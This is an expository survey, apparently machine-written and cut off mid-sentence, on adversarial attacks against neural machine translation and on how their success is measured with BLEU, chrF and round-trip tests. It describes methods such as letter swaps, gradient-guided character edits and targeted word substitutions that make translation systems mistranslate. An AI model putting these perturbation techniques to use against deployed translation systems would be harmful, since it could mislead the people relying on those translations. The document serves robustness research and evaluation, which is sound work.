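# Adversarial attacks on neural machine translation with actor-critic agents and nearest-candidate token substitution

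## How neural translation systems read a sentence, and what an adversarial input is

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on sentences paired with their human translations in another language. An adversarial example for such a system is a source sentence that someone has altered slightly so that the system translates it badly. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) give the Chinese sentence 耶路撒冷发生自杀爆炸事件, which a translation system rendered as "suicide bombing in jerusalem". When they left out the character 炸, the output became "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe". The character before it, 爆, can mean "bombing" by itself, so a Chinese reader loses very little.

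Such failures also happen without an attacker. In 2017 Facebook's system translated an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" as "attack them", and a man was wrongly arrested. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, trace the error to the system confusing two Arabic words that differ by one character.

### Tokens and embeddings

A translation model works with a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Early neural systems mostly used whole words, and limits on speed and memory kept the list short. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept the 30,000 most frequent words of each language and replaced every other word, whether a rare surname, a technical term or a misspelling, with the same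 "unknown" token.

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, avoided most of this problem by splitting rare words into pieces. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often in the training text, and joins them into a new symbol. It repeats this for a set number of merges. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. In a toy example, the method learns from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and its merges build "low" and, at the end of a word, "er". It then splits "lower", which was not among the training words, into "low" and "er".

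A typing error can prevent these merges. If someone types "lwoer" instead of "lower", a reader still recognizes the word, but the letters of "low" are out of order and can't merge. The model therefore receives "l", "w", "o" and "er" instead of the familiar token "low" followed by "er".

The network computes with numbers, so a lookup table gives every token an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training along with the rest of the network. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) used 512 numbers per token and a shared English-German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, so the table held roughly 19 million numbers. Each of these embeddings is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Many attacks use the distance between such points to choose replacements for a token.

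### From source to translation

Let X stand for the source tokens and y₁, …, yₘ for the tokens of the translation Y. The model assigns a probability to the translation one token at a time:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

An encoder turns the source embeddings into a sequence of vectors. A decoder uses these vectors and the tokens it has already produced to give every token in the target vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system adds a likely token and repeats the step until it produces an end-of-sentence token. Training raises the probability of the human translation by lowering a loss that is large when that probability is small. Many attacks look for inputs that raise this loss.

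Zou and colleagues attacked two architectures of this kind. RNN-search, introduced by Bahdanau and colleagues, is recurrent. Its encoder processes the sentence word by word, once forwards and once backwards, keeping a running summary. It produces one vector per source word, whereas earlier encoder-decoders compressed the whole sentence into a single vector. For each output word, the decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors, a mechanism known as attention. The Transformer, introduced by Vaswani and colleagues, uses attention throughout instead of recurrence, so each of the encoder's six layers connects every source position directly with every other.

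In both designs, the damage from one altered token can spread, because each source vector carries information about the whole sentence and a wrong output word becomes part of the input for the words after it. This is probably why a missing character can ruin the translation of a whole sentence rather than just one word.

### Two scores: BLEU and chrF

Researchers measure a translation against a reference, that is, a human translation of the same sentence. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed the score that most of the attack literature uses. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. The output "the the the the the the the", set against "The cat is on the mat", therefore gets 2/7 for single words and not 7/7. With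 pₙ for the share at length n, c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

where the first factor penalises outputs that are too short. The original scale ran from 0 to 1; later papers multiply by 100. Good translations land far below the top. In the test by Papineni and colleagues a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two, so BLEU figures from different test sets are not directly comparable.

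chrF counts sequences of characters instead of words. It combines the share of the output that occurs in the reference with the share of the reference that occurs in the output, and the version in Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, gives the latter more weight. The difference shows up in a small comparison, with "suicide bombing in jerusalem" as the reference and spaces left out of the character count:

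| Output | Single words that match | Word pairs that match | Three-character sequences that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| suicide bombings in jerusalem | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 21 of 24 |
| eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe | 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 42 |

BLEU is zero for both outputs on this sentence because it multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, and neither output shares a four-word sequence with the reference. This rarely happens on whole test sets, which BLEU is meant for. Comparing character sequences distinguishes a harmless plural from nonsense.

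### Adversarial examples in images

The idea of an adversarial input came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for pictures that a classifier gets wrong after a change too small for people to notice. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the classifier f give a chosen label l, so that f(x + r) = l. The network had labelled one set of pictures correctly, but it labelled every altered copy as an ostrich.

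Random noise does far less harm than changes computed for a particular network. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right 51% of the time when noise made the images hardly readable, but computed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the images altered this way, so an attacker can sometimes prepare an attack on one system and use it on another.

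Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper way to compute the change, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss J tells, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

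Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect using a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, this change shifts its output by εmn. An image has many pixels, so the total shift can be large even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In their demonstration, ε was the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, is a panda that the network labels a gibbon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the same definition, a natural-looking input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network answer wrongly, and also illustrates it with a panda.

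### Why sentences are harder to attack

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change "bombing" slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. The gradient gives a direction in embedding space, but a small step in that direction will almost always end at a point that isn't the embedding of any token. The attacker then has to choose a real token, which may be some distance away, and the loss there may differ from what the gradient predicted.

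Michel and colleagues also point out that a reader will generally notice even one altered character, and that text has no standard measure of distance comparable to pixel differences in images. A visible change may also alter the meaning. If someone changes "guilty" to "innocent" and the translation changes to match, the system has translated correctly. Michel and colleagues therefore ask that changes to the source preserve its meaning. Four years later, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, still named discrete tokens and the lack of a measure of imperceptibility as the obstacles to adapting image attacks to text.

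### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack aims only to make the output worse, which in translation usually means a lower score against the reference. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong output. With the fast gradient sign method, an untargeted attack steps up the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack steps down the loss for the label t that the attacker wants:

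$$x' = x-\epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,t)\right)$$

For translation, the target is typically a word. The distinction matters because some errors do more harm than others. Ebrahimi and colleagues remark that "attack them" is a much worse translation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle" is.

Attacks also differ in the access they need to the victim model, the translation system under attack. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to submit sentences and inspect the translations. Some black-box attacks damage the input without querying the victim model.

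### The first attacks on translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added typing errors to the source side of a collection of translated TED talks and left the reference translations unchanged. Nematus, a recurrent system with subword tokens, scored 34.22 BLEU on clean text when translating from German to English. Swapping two neighbouring letters inside every word of four letters or more lowered its score to 3.39, and replacing one letter per word with one from an adjacent key on the keyboard lowered it to 0.61.

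Few real texts have an error in every word. Belinkov and Bisk also ran a more realistic test, using errors that people had actually made, collected from Wikipedia revisions and the writing of language learners. They had such errors for about 40% of the words in the German test text, and inserting them left Nematus with a score of 10.68. The same kind of errors lowered Google Translate's German score from 38.7 to 18.6, and a spelling checker raised it only to 25.0. On Czech, the checker lowered the score slightly. People cope far better with misspelled text. A native German speaker had no trouble translating a passage with scrambled letters that all three systems in the study failed to translate properly.

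Ebrahimi and colleagues asked how much more damage an attacker could do with the gradients in hand. Their victim model built its representation of each source word from the word's letters. It received each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place for that letter, so replacing the letter a with b moves the 1 from one place to another. The gradient then gives an estimate of how much the replacement would raise the loss:

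$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement in the sentence. Insertions, deletions and swaps work in a similar way. The estimates correlated only moderately with the true rise in loss (0.61), but that was enough to rank the changes.

Using the gradient to choose edits helped surprisingly little in an untargeted attack. The German system scored about 32 BLEU on clean text. Replacing one letter per word reduced the score to 4.50 when the replacements were chosen with the gradient, and to 6.87 when they were random. With swaps, random choice did slightly more damage than the gradient, 4.74 against 4.94. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that untargeted attacks on such a brittle system are a poor way to compare attackers, and that attacks with a specific goal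 are better.

They tried either to remove a chosen word from the translation, which they call a controlled attack, or to replace it with another word, which is a targeted attack. Successful removals from German sentences took 1.9 character changes on average with gradients and 6.5 without, and the white-box attacker queried the model about a quarter as often. In one targeted attack, "Psychotherapeut" became "Psy6hothearpeiut" and the translation changed from "therapist" to "psychopath". Targeted attacks succeeded much less often than controlled ones, and their success rate fell steeply when the model gave the new word a low probability. Swapping in the model's hundredth most likely word worked less than a tenth as often as swapping in its second most likely.

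The harder goals also required heavier edits. To replace "competition" with "throwaway", the hundredth choice in that case, the attack turned "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No German reader could recover the original word from that string, so there seems to be little reason to expect a translation system to do so.

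## When a changed sentence counts as an adversarial example

Michel and colleagues proposed that an adversarial perturbation should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation.

The criterion supports an argument that most attack papers rely on, often without spelling it out:

1. The change leaves the meaning of the source sentence as it was.
2. The old reference is therefore still a correct translation.
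3. If the output now scores lower against that reference, the system is at fault.

The argument is appealing because researchers need the original reference translations to stay valid. Commissioning a new human translation for each of several thousand altered sentences would be impractical.

### The success score

Write x for the original sentence, x′ for the changed one, y for the reference and f for the victim model, so that f(x) is its translation of x. A similarity function s returns 1 for identical sentences and 0 for sentences with nothing in common. Michel and colleagues mainly used chrF, because it agreed better with human raters than BLEU did. The source similarity is s(x, x′). The relative decrease d is the share of the original translation score that disappears:

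$$d=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y,f(x))-s(y,f(x'))}{s(y,f(x))}\right)$$

Dividing by the original score makes language pairs easier to compare. A French-English system usually starts from a higher score than a Czech-English one and so has more points to lose. The success of an attack is the sum

$$S=s(x,x')+d$$

The source has lost 1 − s(x, x′), so S is greater than 1 exactly when the translation has lost a larger share than the source. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) makes the same comparison, in which an attack achieves nothing if it distorts the sentence and its translation about equally.

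Michel and colleagues illustrate the score with two French sentences to which an attack added typing errors:

| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès. | C'était en Juillet 1969. |
| Changed | Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès. | C'étiat en Jiullet 1969. |
| Reference | They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits. | This is from July, 1969. |
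| Output before | They direct it directly by engaging more cases. | This was in July 1969. |
| Output after | de plus. | This is. in 1969. |
| Source similarity | 0.8089 | 0.5446 |
| Relative decrease | 0.8406 | 0 |
| Success | 1.65 | 0.54 |

The first attack clearly succeeds, because a French reader can easily understand the sentence despite its three typing errors, while the system reduces it to two French words.

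The second attack counts as a failure, but the score seems wrong for both the source and the translation. The two typing errors are no worse than those in the first sentence, but this sentence is shorter, so the source similarity drops to 0.54. The translation loses "July" and changes "was" to "is". The change to "is" happens to match the reference, which apparently makes up for the missing month. A person comparing the sentences would probably call this attack a modest success.

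An attack can also get a high sum despite a large drop in source similarity. One that halves the similarity and removes 60% of the translation score gets 1.1, although little of the original meaning may be left. Michel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is necessary.

Michel and colleagues attacked twelve systems, covering three source languages, two architectures, and both word and subword tokens. For each system, the sum of their two averages was between 1.03 and 1.10 for letter swaps, 0.91 and 0.98 for replacing words with close neighbours in embedding space, and 0.93 and 1.01 for unrestricted word replacement. By this standard, most of the word replacements damaged the source more than the translation. Part of the gap may come from chrF, since a swap leaves most character sequences intact while a good synonym may share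 none with the word it replaces. When they measured the source with METEOR, a score designed to credit synonyms, the neighbour replacements scored higher than the swaps for Czech and German, but not for French.

### Does the meaning survive?

The first premise often fails. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked it in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* for attacks that try to put a chosen word into the translation or remove one. Such an attack can be recorded as a success even though the system translates the changed sentence correctly. For example, it can write "sleeping" into the English sentence to make the Chinese word for "sleeping" appear, or delete "working" to make the Chinese word for "working" disappear.

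Wu and colleagues ran several attacks on 1,418 English-Chinese sentence pairs and used a bilingual dictionary to find these cases. Between 25% and 68% of the supposed adversarial examples were invalid, depending on the attack. The crudest method, replacing 30% of the tokens at random, removed the chosen word from the translation 54% of the time, but in 64% of these successes the source sentence had lost the word too. The most effective method's success rate fell from 85% to about 33% once the invalid examples were subtracted.

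They then proposed stricter rules. The attacker may change only the words around the chosen source word, the sentence must remain fluent and meaningful, and none of the word's dictionary translations may appear in the output. The last rule matters because changing the surrounding words can change the correct translation. The right translation of "working" may be 工作 in one sentence and 作用 in another, so a system that switches between them accordingly is translating correctly.

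Under these rules, random replacement succeeded only 11% of the time against a Transformer. An attack that Wu and colleagues designed for these rules still reached 73%, so the weakness is real even though earlier figures exaggerated it. The rules don't require a reference translation of the whole sentence, so the rest of the sentence can change its meaning as long as it makes sense. Wu and colleagues instead use a dictionary to check whether the system still translates one unchanged word, so a correct translation that the dictionary doesn't list would count as an error.

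### Does the old reference still apply?

Even a change that looks mild can make the original reference translation wrong. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a Chinese sentence in which the chair of a conference credits high and new technologies with the development of several continents. A synonym-replacement attack changed three expressions, and one of the changes turned 高新技术 ("high and new technology") into 高层 ("high-level leadership"). The system followed the new wording, so its translation credited the high-level leadership with promoting growth.

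That is what the changed sentence means, but the BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86. The two Chinese sentences have a BLEU similarity of 61.34, so the success formula gives 0.61 + 0.93 = 1.54, almost as much as for the French sentence that came out as "de plus". The formula doesn't distinguish a system that broke down from one that translated what it received. Zou and colleagues give the same warning about their own measure, because testing against references that no longer match can easily produce a large relative decrease.

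The third premise also has a weakness, because a sentence has many correct translations and the reference is only one of them. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, notes that professional translators may follow slightly different conventions. If an attacker replaces a source word with a synonym and the system then uses a synonym in its translation, the score drops even though the old reference is still acceptable and the new output is fine.

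The argument is strongest for typos that readers correct without thinking, because these clearly don't change the meaning. It is much weaker for word replacement, where someone has to check each premise.

### Three hard cases

Zou and colleagues quote a perturbation they consider undesirable from earlier work. It changed "Two man are playing on the street corner" to "Two man are playing frisbee in the park". The German output changed from "Zwei Männer spielen an einer Straßenecke" to "Zwei Männer spielen frisbee im park". Apart from capitalization, the second translation is as good as the first, so the large change in output is not a translation error.

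The success score should reject this example, because the source has changed as much as the translation. As a rough check, similarity can be measured as the share of the original's three-character sequences that survive, ignoring spaces and using the first German output as the reference. The English sentence keeps 16 of 31 and the German one 15 of 33, so S is 1.06, a success. Dividing by the number of sequences in the new sentences instead gives just under 1.00, a failure. When a system faithfully translates a changed meaning, S will tend to be near 1, and whether it falls above or below 1 depends on the spelling of the two languages.

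The second case mixes a legitimate change with a real error. Sadrizadeh and colleagues took an English sentence that begins "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers" and replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". The French output now meant roughly "Quebec, which is part of the country's biggest experiment, has 5,000 drivers". The new name is correct, but the translation wrongly drops "the most eager" and the enlisting. Sadrizadeh and colleagues mark the two kinds of change in different colours, but their automatic test can't separate them, because it counts an attack as successful if the BLEU score falls below half its original value.

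They defend such edits by arguing that a system which translates a medical text well should still do so after someone changes the patient's name. This is reasonable, but it replaces the first premise: the meaning has changed, and the claim is now that the new sentence is no harder to translate than the old one. The old reference is then almost right, and how much the mismatch lowers the score depends on sentence length. The French reference for the Oregon sentence has 18 words. An output that differs from it only in the fifth word, the name, would score 84 out of 100, far above the halfway mark. In a seven-word sentence, changing the middle word leaves no four-word sequence that matches the reference, so the plain BLEU formula returns zero. On short sentences, a correctly translated new name can therefore be counted as a successful attack.

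In the third case the output should have changed and didn't. In October 2020 a user reported that Google Translate translated "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election" into the same Chinese sentence, which said he had won. Zhang and colleagues use the example to show that reversing the meaning of the source can also expose a failure. This is arguably a worse error than the one in the Quebec sentence, since a reader of the Chinese can't notice it. But the output is as close to the old reference as before, so the relative decrease is zero and S can't exceed 1. An evaluation that requires the meaning to be preserved would exclude the sentence.

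Checking surface similarity wouldn't reliably enforce that exclusion either. Replacing "win" with "lost" preserves 20 of the sentence's 25 three-character sequences, while correcting it to "won" preserves 22. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern about attacks that replace a word with one nearby in embedding space, since a word's antonyms can be as close to it as its synonyms.

### Comparing the new sentence with its own translation

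All three difficulties arise because the new translation is judged against the reference for the original sentence. One way to avoid them is to check whether the new translation fits the new source. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, remark that what counts as an adversary is unclear for translation, since the output is not a class that is simply right or wrong. They define an adversary using a probing function, which tests the translation for one particular property.

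One of Zhao, Dua and Singh's probing functions looks for dropped verbs. It passes only if the changed English sentence contains two given verbs and the German output contains just one of them. Google Translate failed in this way on "People sitting in a living room eating", leaving out the eating as an activity. The original sentence was about a dim restaurant, but the fault is visible from the new sentence and its translation alone. Other probing functions reveal no fault. When the researchers searched for English sentences that would bring the verb "stehen" (to stand) into the German, they found sentences about people standing, and they say that such examples don't expose a vulnerability.

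*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) also narrows the question to one property, the class that a classifier assigns to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review. The attack should change the translation's class but not the source's. In a check on English-French translation, 72% of the changed sentences kept their class in English. For the other 28%, a new class in French may be correct because the English class changed too. The attacker can require the English class to stay the same, which raises the figure to 100%, although the classifier's label only approximates a reader's judgment.

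These tests catch only the kinds of error that someone thought of in advance. Zhang and colleagues wanted a general one.

### Translating there and back

Their solution is round-trip translation. A second system g translates the victim model's output back into the source language, and the result should resemble the sentence that went in. With x̂ = g(f(x)) for the reconstructed original and x̂′ = g(f(x′)) for the reconstructed changed sentence, the adversarial effect is

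$$E(x,x')=s(x,\hat{x})-s(x',\hat{x}')$$

where s is the BLEU score. A changed sentence counts as adversarial if E reaches a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. The edit also has to be small, and the original sentence has to translate well and survive its own round trip. To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues average the decrease over all sentences, either in BLEU points or as a percentage of the original reconstruction score.

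The old reference now serves only to confirm that the original translation was good. The changed sentence may mean something else, even the opposite, because the method compares it with a reconstruction of that same sentence. Zhang and colleagues still require the changed sentence to be an ordinary one, with correctly spelled words and unchanged grammar, and their word-swap attack filters its candidates accordingly.

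The frisbee sentence should now cause no trouble. A good backward system would return something close to it, and E would be small.

For the election sentence, suppose that g turns the Chinese into "John Biden just won the election". The original has "win" in place of "won" and the changed sentence has "lost", so each differs from its reconstruction in one word. BLEU penalises the slip in grammar as heavily as the reversal of the facts, so E is zero and the test misses the example that motivated it. If the original had read "won", its reconstruction would have been perfect, the changed sentence would have shared no four-word sequence with its reconstruction, and E would have taken its highest possible value.

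Whether a changed sentence counts as an adversarial example also depends heavily on g. For Chinese, Zhang and colleagues trained a backward system and then fine-tuned it on the test sets they planned to attack. It scored 82.94 BLEU from English to Chinese, which they take as a sign that it was reliable enough. But the fine-tuning data included the original Chinese sentences and not the altered ones. This would probably raise s(x, x̂) more than s(x′, x̂′), making attacks look more harmful than they were.

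### Checking the backward system

A failed round trip doesn't show which of the two systems failed. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a Chinese sentence in which 巨大 ("huge") was replaced with 轻便 ("light"). The victim model translated the new sentence well, but the backward system translated the English badly. The reconstruction score fell, and the single round trip method counted this as the victim model's failure. Lai and colleagues report that the problem remains even after fine-tuning the backward system on the test sets.

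They therefore add a second round trip that starts from the target language. The first quantity is the effect that Zhang and colleagues measured, as a share of the original reconstruction score:

$$d_{\text{src}}=\frac{s(x,\hat{x})-s(x',\hat{x}')}{s(x,\hat{x})}$$

For the second, let y′ = f(x′) be the victim model's translation of the changed sentence. The backward system translates y′ into the source language and the victim model translates the result forward again, giving ŷ′ = f(g(y′)). The reference y makes the same journey and becomes ŷ = f(g(y)). Then

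$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\frac{s(y,\hat{y})-s(y',\hat{y}')}{s(y,\hat{y})}$$

A changed sentence counts as an authentic adversarial example if

$$d_{\text{src}}>\beta\quad\text{and}\quad d_{\text{tgt}}<\gamma$$

The first condition shows that something went wrong between x′ and its reconstruction. The second is meant to rule out the backward system g as the cause, because if y′ comes back nearly intact, g can't have distorted it much, and the error must lie with f. In the "light" example, the backward step garbles the sentence, so y′ should come back damaged, d_tgt should be large, and the test should discard the example.

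Lai and colleagues applied both tests to altered versions of their training sentences. The percentages here are shares of all the sentences in each collection:

| | Chinese to English | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training sentences | 1,252,977 | 5,859,951 | 2,037,962 |
| Pass the single round trip | 1,236,485 (99%) | 2,670,044 (46%) | 1,639,661 (80%) |
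| Pass both round trips | 956,308 (76%) | 2,336,285 (40%) | 1,466,756 (72%) |

The second test removed 23% of the Chinese examples that had passed the first, 12.5% of the German ones and about 11% of the French ones. If the second test is correct, a sizeable minority of the examples identified with a single round trip provide no evidence about the victim model.

The thresholds matter at least as much. With β at 0.01, a changed sentence passes the first condition if its reconstruction score is more than 1% below that of the original, and nearly every Chinese sentence did. A definition that counts 99% of altered sentences as adversarial is too loose to show much about how fragile a system is, though it may still serve Lai and colleagues' purpose of collecting extra training material. A γ of 0.5 is also generous, since it treats the backward system as not at fault even when the reconstruction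 of y′ scores almost 50% worse than that of the reference.

The final step of the second round trip also uses the victim model. If that step goes wrong, d_tgt rises and the test rejects an example in which the victim model may have caused the error. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they lose a small number of authentic examples this way.

Errors in the other direction are also possible, when the backward system makes a mistake that the victim model then reverses. English "light" can refer to weight or to a lamp. Suppose the victim model correctly translates 轻便 as "light", but the backward system translates "light" into the Chinese word for lamplight. The victim model then translates that word as "light" again. The English is unchanged, so d_tgt stays low, but the Chinese reconstruction is wrong, so d_src is high. The test would wrongly attribute the backward system's error to the victim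 model. Conversely, if both systems have learned the same wrong pairing of two words, the backward system undoes the victim model's mistake and neither quantity reflects it. This is a plausible risk when the two systems learn from the same sentence pairs.

Lai and colleagues offer some evidence that the second condition selects better examples. Besides changing the source, they had a language model make matching changes to the reference, so that when 拥护 ("support") became 反对 ("oppose"), the English changed from "support" to "oppose". Against these updated references, the victim model averaged 11.2 BLEU on examples from the single round trip and 8.0 on those that also met a very strict γ. The lower score is evidence of worse translation only if the updated references are accurate, and the language model may have made mistakes in them.

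## How damage to a translation is measured

The success score and the round-trip tests both depend on a measure of how similar two sentences are. If that measure reflects meaning poorly, the results for an attack can be wrong even when the rest of the test is done carefully.

### Do BLEU and chrF agree with people?

Michel and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgment on 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English sentences. Each French pair contained an original sentence and its altered version. Of the English pairs, 900 contained a reference and the translation of an altered sentence, and 300 contained a reference and the translation of an unaltered one. A third of the altered sentences were made by swapping letters, a third by replacing words with close neighbours in embedding space, and a third by replacing words without restriction. Equal numbers had one,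 two or three changed words.

Annotators rated how similar the two sentences were in meaning:

| Rating | The two sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | mean completely different things, or one makes no sense |
| 1 | share a topic but not a meaning |
| 2 | differ in some of the key information |
| 3 | agree on the key information and differ in details |
| 4 | mean essentially the same, with some unnatural wording |
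| 5 | mean essentially the same, and both are well formed |

Two people rated each pair independently. If they disagreed, an expert auditor decided. Michel and colleagues then calculated how closely each automatic score followed these ratings, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none:

| | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
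| French source sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| – letter swaps only | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| – neighbour replacements only | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| – unrestricted replacements only | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |

chrF came closest to the human ratings in both languages, although its lead over METEOR is statistically significant only in French. Even chrF is a rough guide. A correlation of 0.586 means that it accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.586² = 0.34). For BLEU on the English side the share is about an eighth. Neither score can be trusted on a single sentence. Averages over a test set are safer, as long as the errors don't all go in the same direction.

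All three scores did worst on letter swaps, though BLEU did equally badly on at least one other attack. This is awkward because the success test relies on chrF, and swaps were the only attack that consistently passed it.

Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs with a human rating of 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. Many pairs with lower ratings could also score above 78, so this result alone does not justify using it as a cut-off for preserved meaning.

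### Dividing the damage by the size of the edit

Zou and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to replace tokens in source sentences. To compare it with other attacks, they divide the relative loss in BLEU by the amount of change in the source. They measure that change with chrBLEU, which is BLEU calculated on characters and runs from 0 to 1. In the same notation as the success score, the normalised relative decrease is

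$$\text{RD}=\frac{\text{BLEU}(f(x),y)-\text{BLEU}(f(x'),y)}{(1-\text{chrBLEU}(x',x))\cdot\text{BLEU}(f(x),y)}$$

Their English-German Transformer scored 29.05 on the original test sentences. The agent's edits left a chrBLEU of 0.875 and lowered the translation score to 19.29, so

$$\text{RD}=\frac{29.05-19.29}{(1-0.875)\times 29.05}=\frac{9.76}{0.125\times 29.05}\approx 2.69$$

As with the success score, a value above 1 means that the translation lost a larger share than the source did.

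The ranking above that line can be badly misleading. Random character noise in 20% of the tokens lowered the same system's score by 10.3 BLEU points, close to the agent's 9.8. But the noise left a chrBLEU of 0.949, so the divisor was 0.051 instead of 0.125, and RD came to 6.94. By this measure, random noise is more than twice as good an attack as the trained agent. Human raters disagreed, giving the agent's sentences an average of 3.79 on the scale from 0 to 5 and the noisy ones 2.39. Zou and colleagues had them judge a random tenth of the sentences without knowing which attack had produced each one.

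Counting characters is part of the problem, because a few wrong letters can make a word unreadable while leaving most of the sentence's characters in place. Adding the two quantities, as the success score does, doesn't solve this. With chrBLEU as the source similarity, the sum is 0.949 + 0.354 = 1.30 for the noise and 0.875 + 0.336 = 1.21 for the agent, so the noise still scores higher, though by much less.

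Because RD divides the relative loss in BLEU by the share of the source changed, an attack that changes very little can score high even if it does little damage. An attack that changes 1% of the source and lowers BLEU by 5% gets an RD of 5, while one that changes 20% and lowers BLEU by 60% gets only 3. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, raising the share of noisy tokens from 20% to 40% increased the loss from 10.3 to 17.9 BLEU points but lowered RD from 6.94 to 5.99.

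Zou and colleagues mark the results for random noise as illegitimate and leave them out of the comparison. This is sensible given the low human ratings, but it means RD can't be used without human ratings.

Comparisons between source languages are also difficult. Noise in 20% of the tokens leaves a chrBLEU of 0.949 in English and 0.892 in Chinese, probably because many Chinese words have only one or two characters, so each changed character is a larger share of the text. The divisor in RD is therefore about twice as large for Chinese (0.108 against 0.051). RD for this noise was 6.94 from English to German and 2.02 from Chinese to English, which makes the English-German Transformer look more than three times as fragile. The actual losses were 35% and 22% of the BLEU score, a ratio of only 1.6, and the rest of the gap comes from the difference in writing systems.

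### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of sentences on which an attack damages the translation enough to count as a success. Sadrizadeh and colleagues set the threshold at half the original BLEU score.

A success rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how far the score fell. In one test, Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked mBART50, a multilingual translation system, without using its gradients. From English to Chinese, their attack TransFool succeeded on 63% of the sentences, and the word-swap attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 40%. However, TransFool lowered the translations' chrF score by 27%, while the word-swap attack lowered it by 52%.

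The choice of BLEU for the limit also matters, because BLEU drops faster than chrF when words change. Against an English-French system from the Marian family, TransFool removed 57% of the BLEU score but only 23% of the chrF score. TransFool checks BLEU as it searches and stops once the score has fallen to 40% of the original, so it may pick sentences with unusually low BLEU scores, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. An attack that replaces words with their neighbours and doesn't check BLEU showed nearly the same gap, with losses of 36% and 16%.

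### Similarity and fluency of the changed sentence

Character overlap penalises synonyms, so many attack papers measure the source with a sentence encoder instead. This is a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers. With u for the original sentence's list and v for that of the changed one, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

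Sadrizadeh and colleagues score how well an altered sentence keeps its original meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which its developers trained on several language tasks. TransFool's sentences averaged 0.85 out of a maximum of 1 in the English-French test. That isn't strong evidence that meaning survived, because Seq2Sick, an older attack that the researchers adapted for comparison, averaged 0.75, and its version of the sentence about Oregon begins "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments".

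For fluency, the usual measure is perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model. If p is the probability that the model gives to each of the k tokens after the ones before it,

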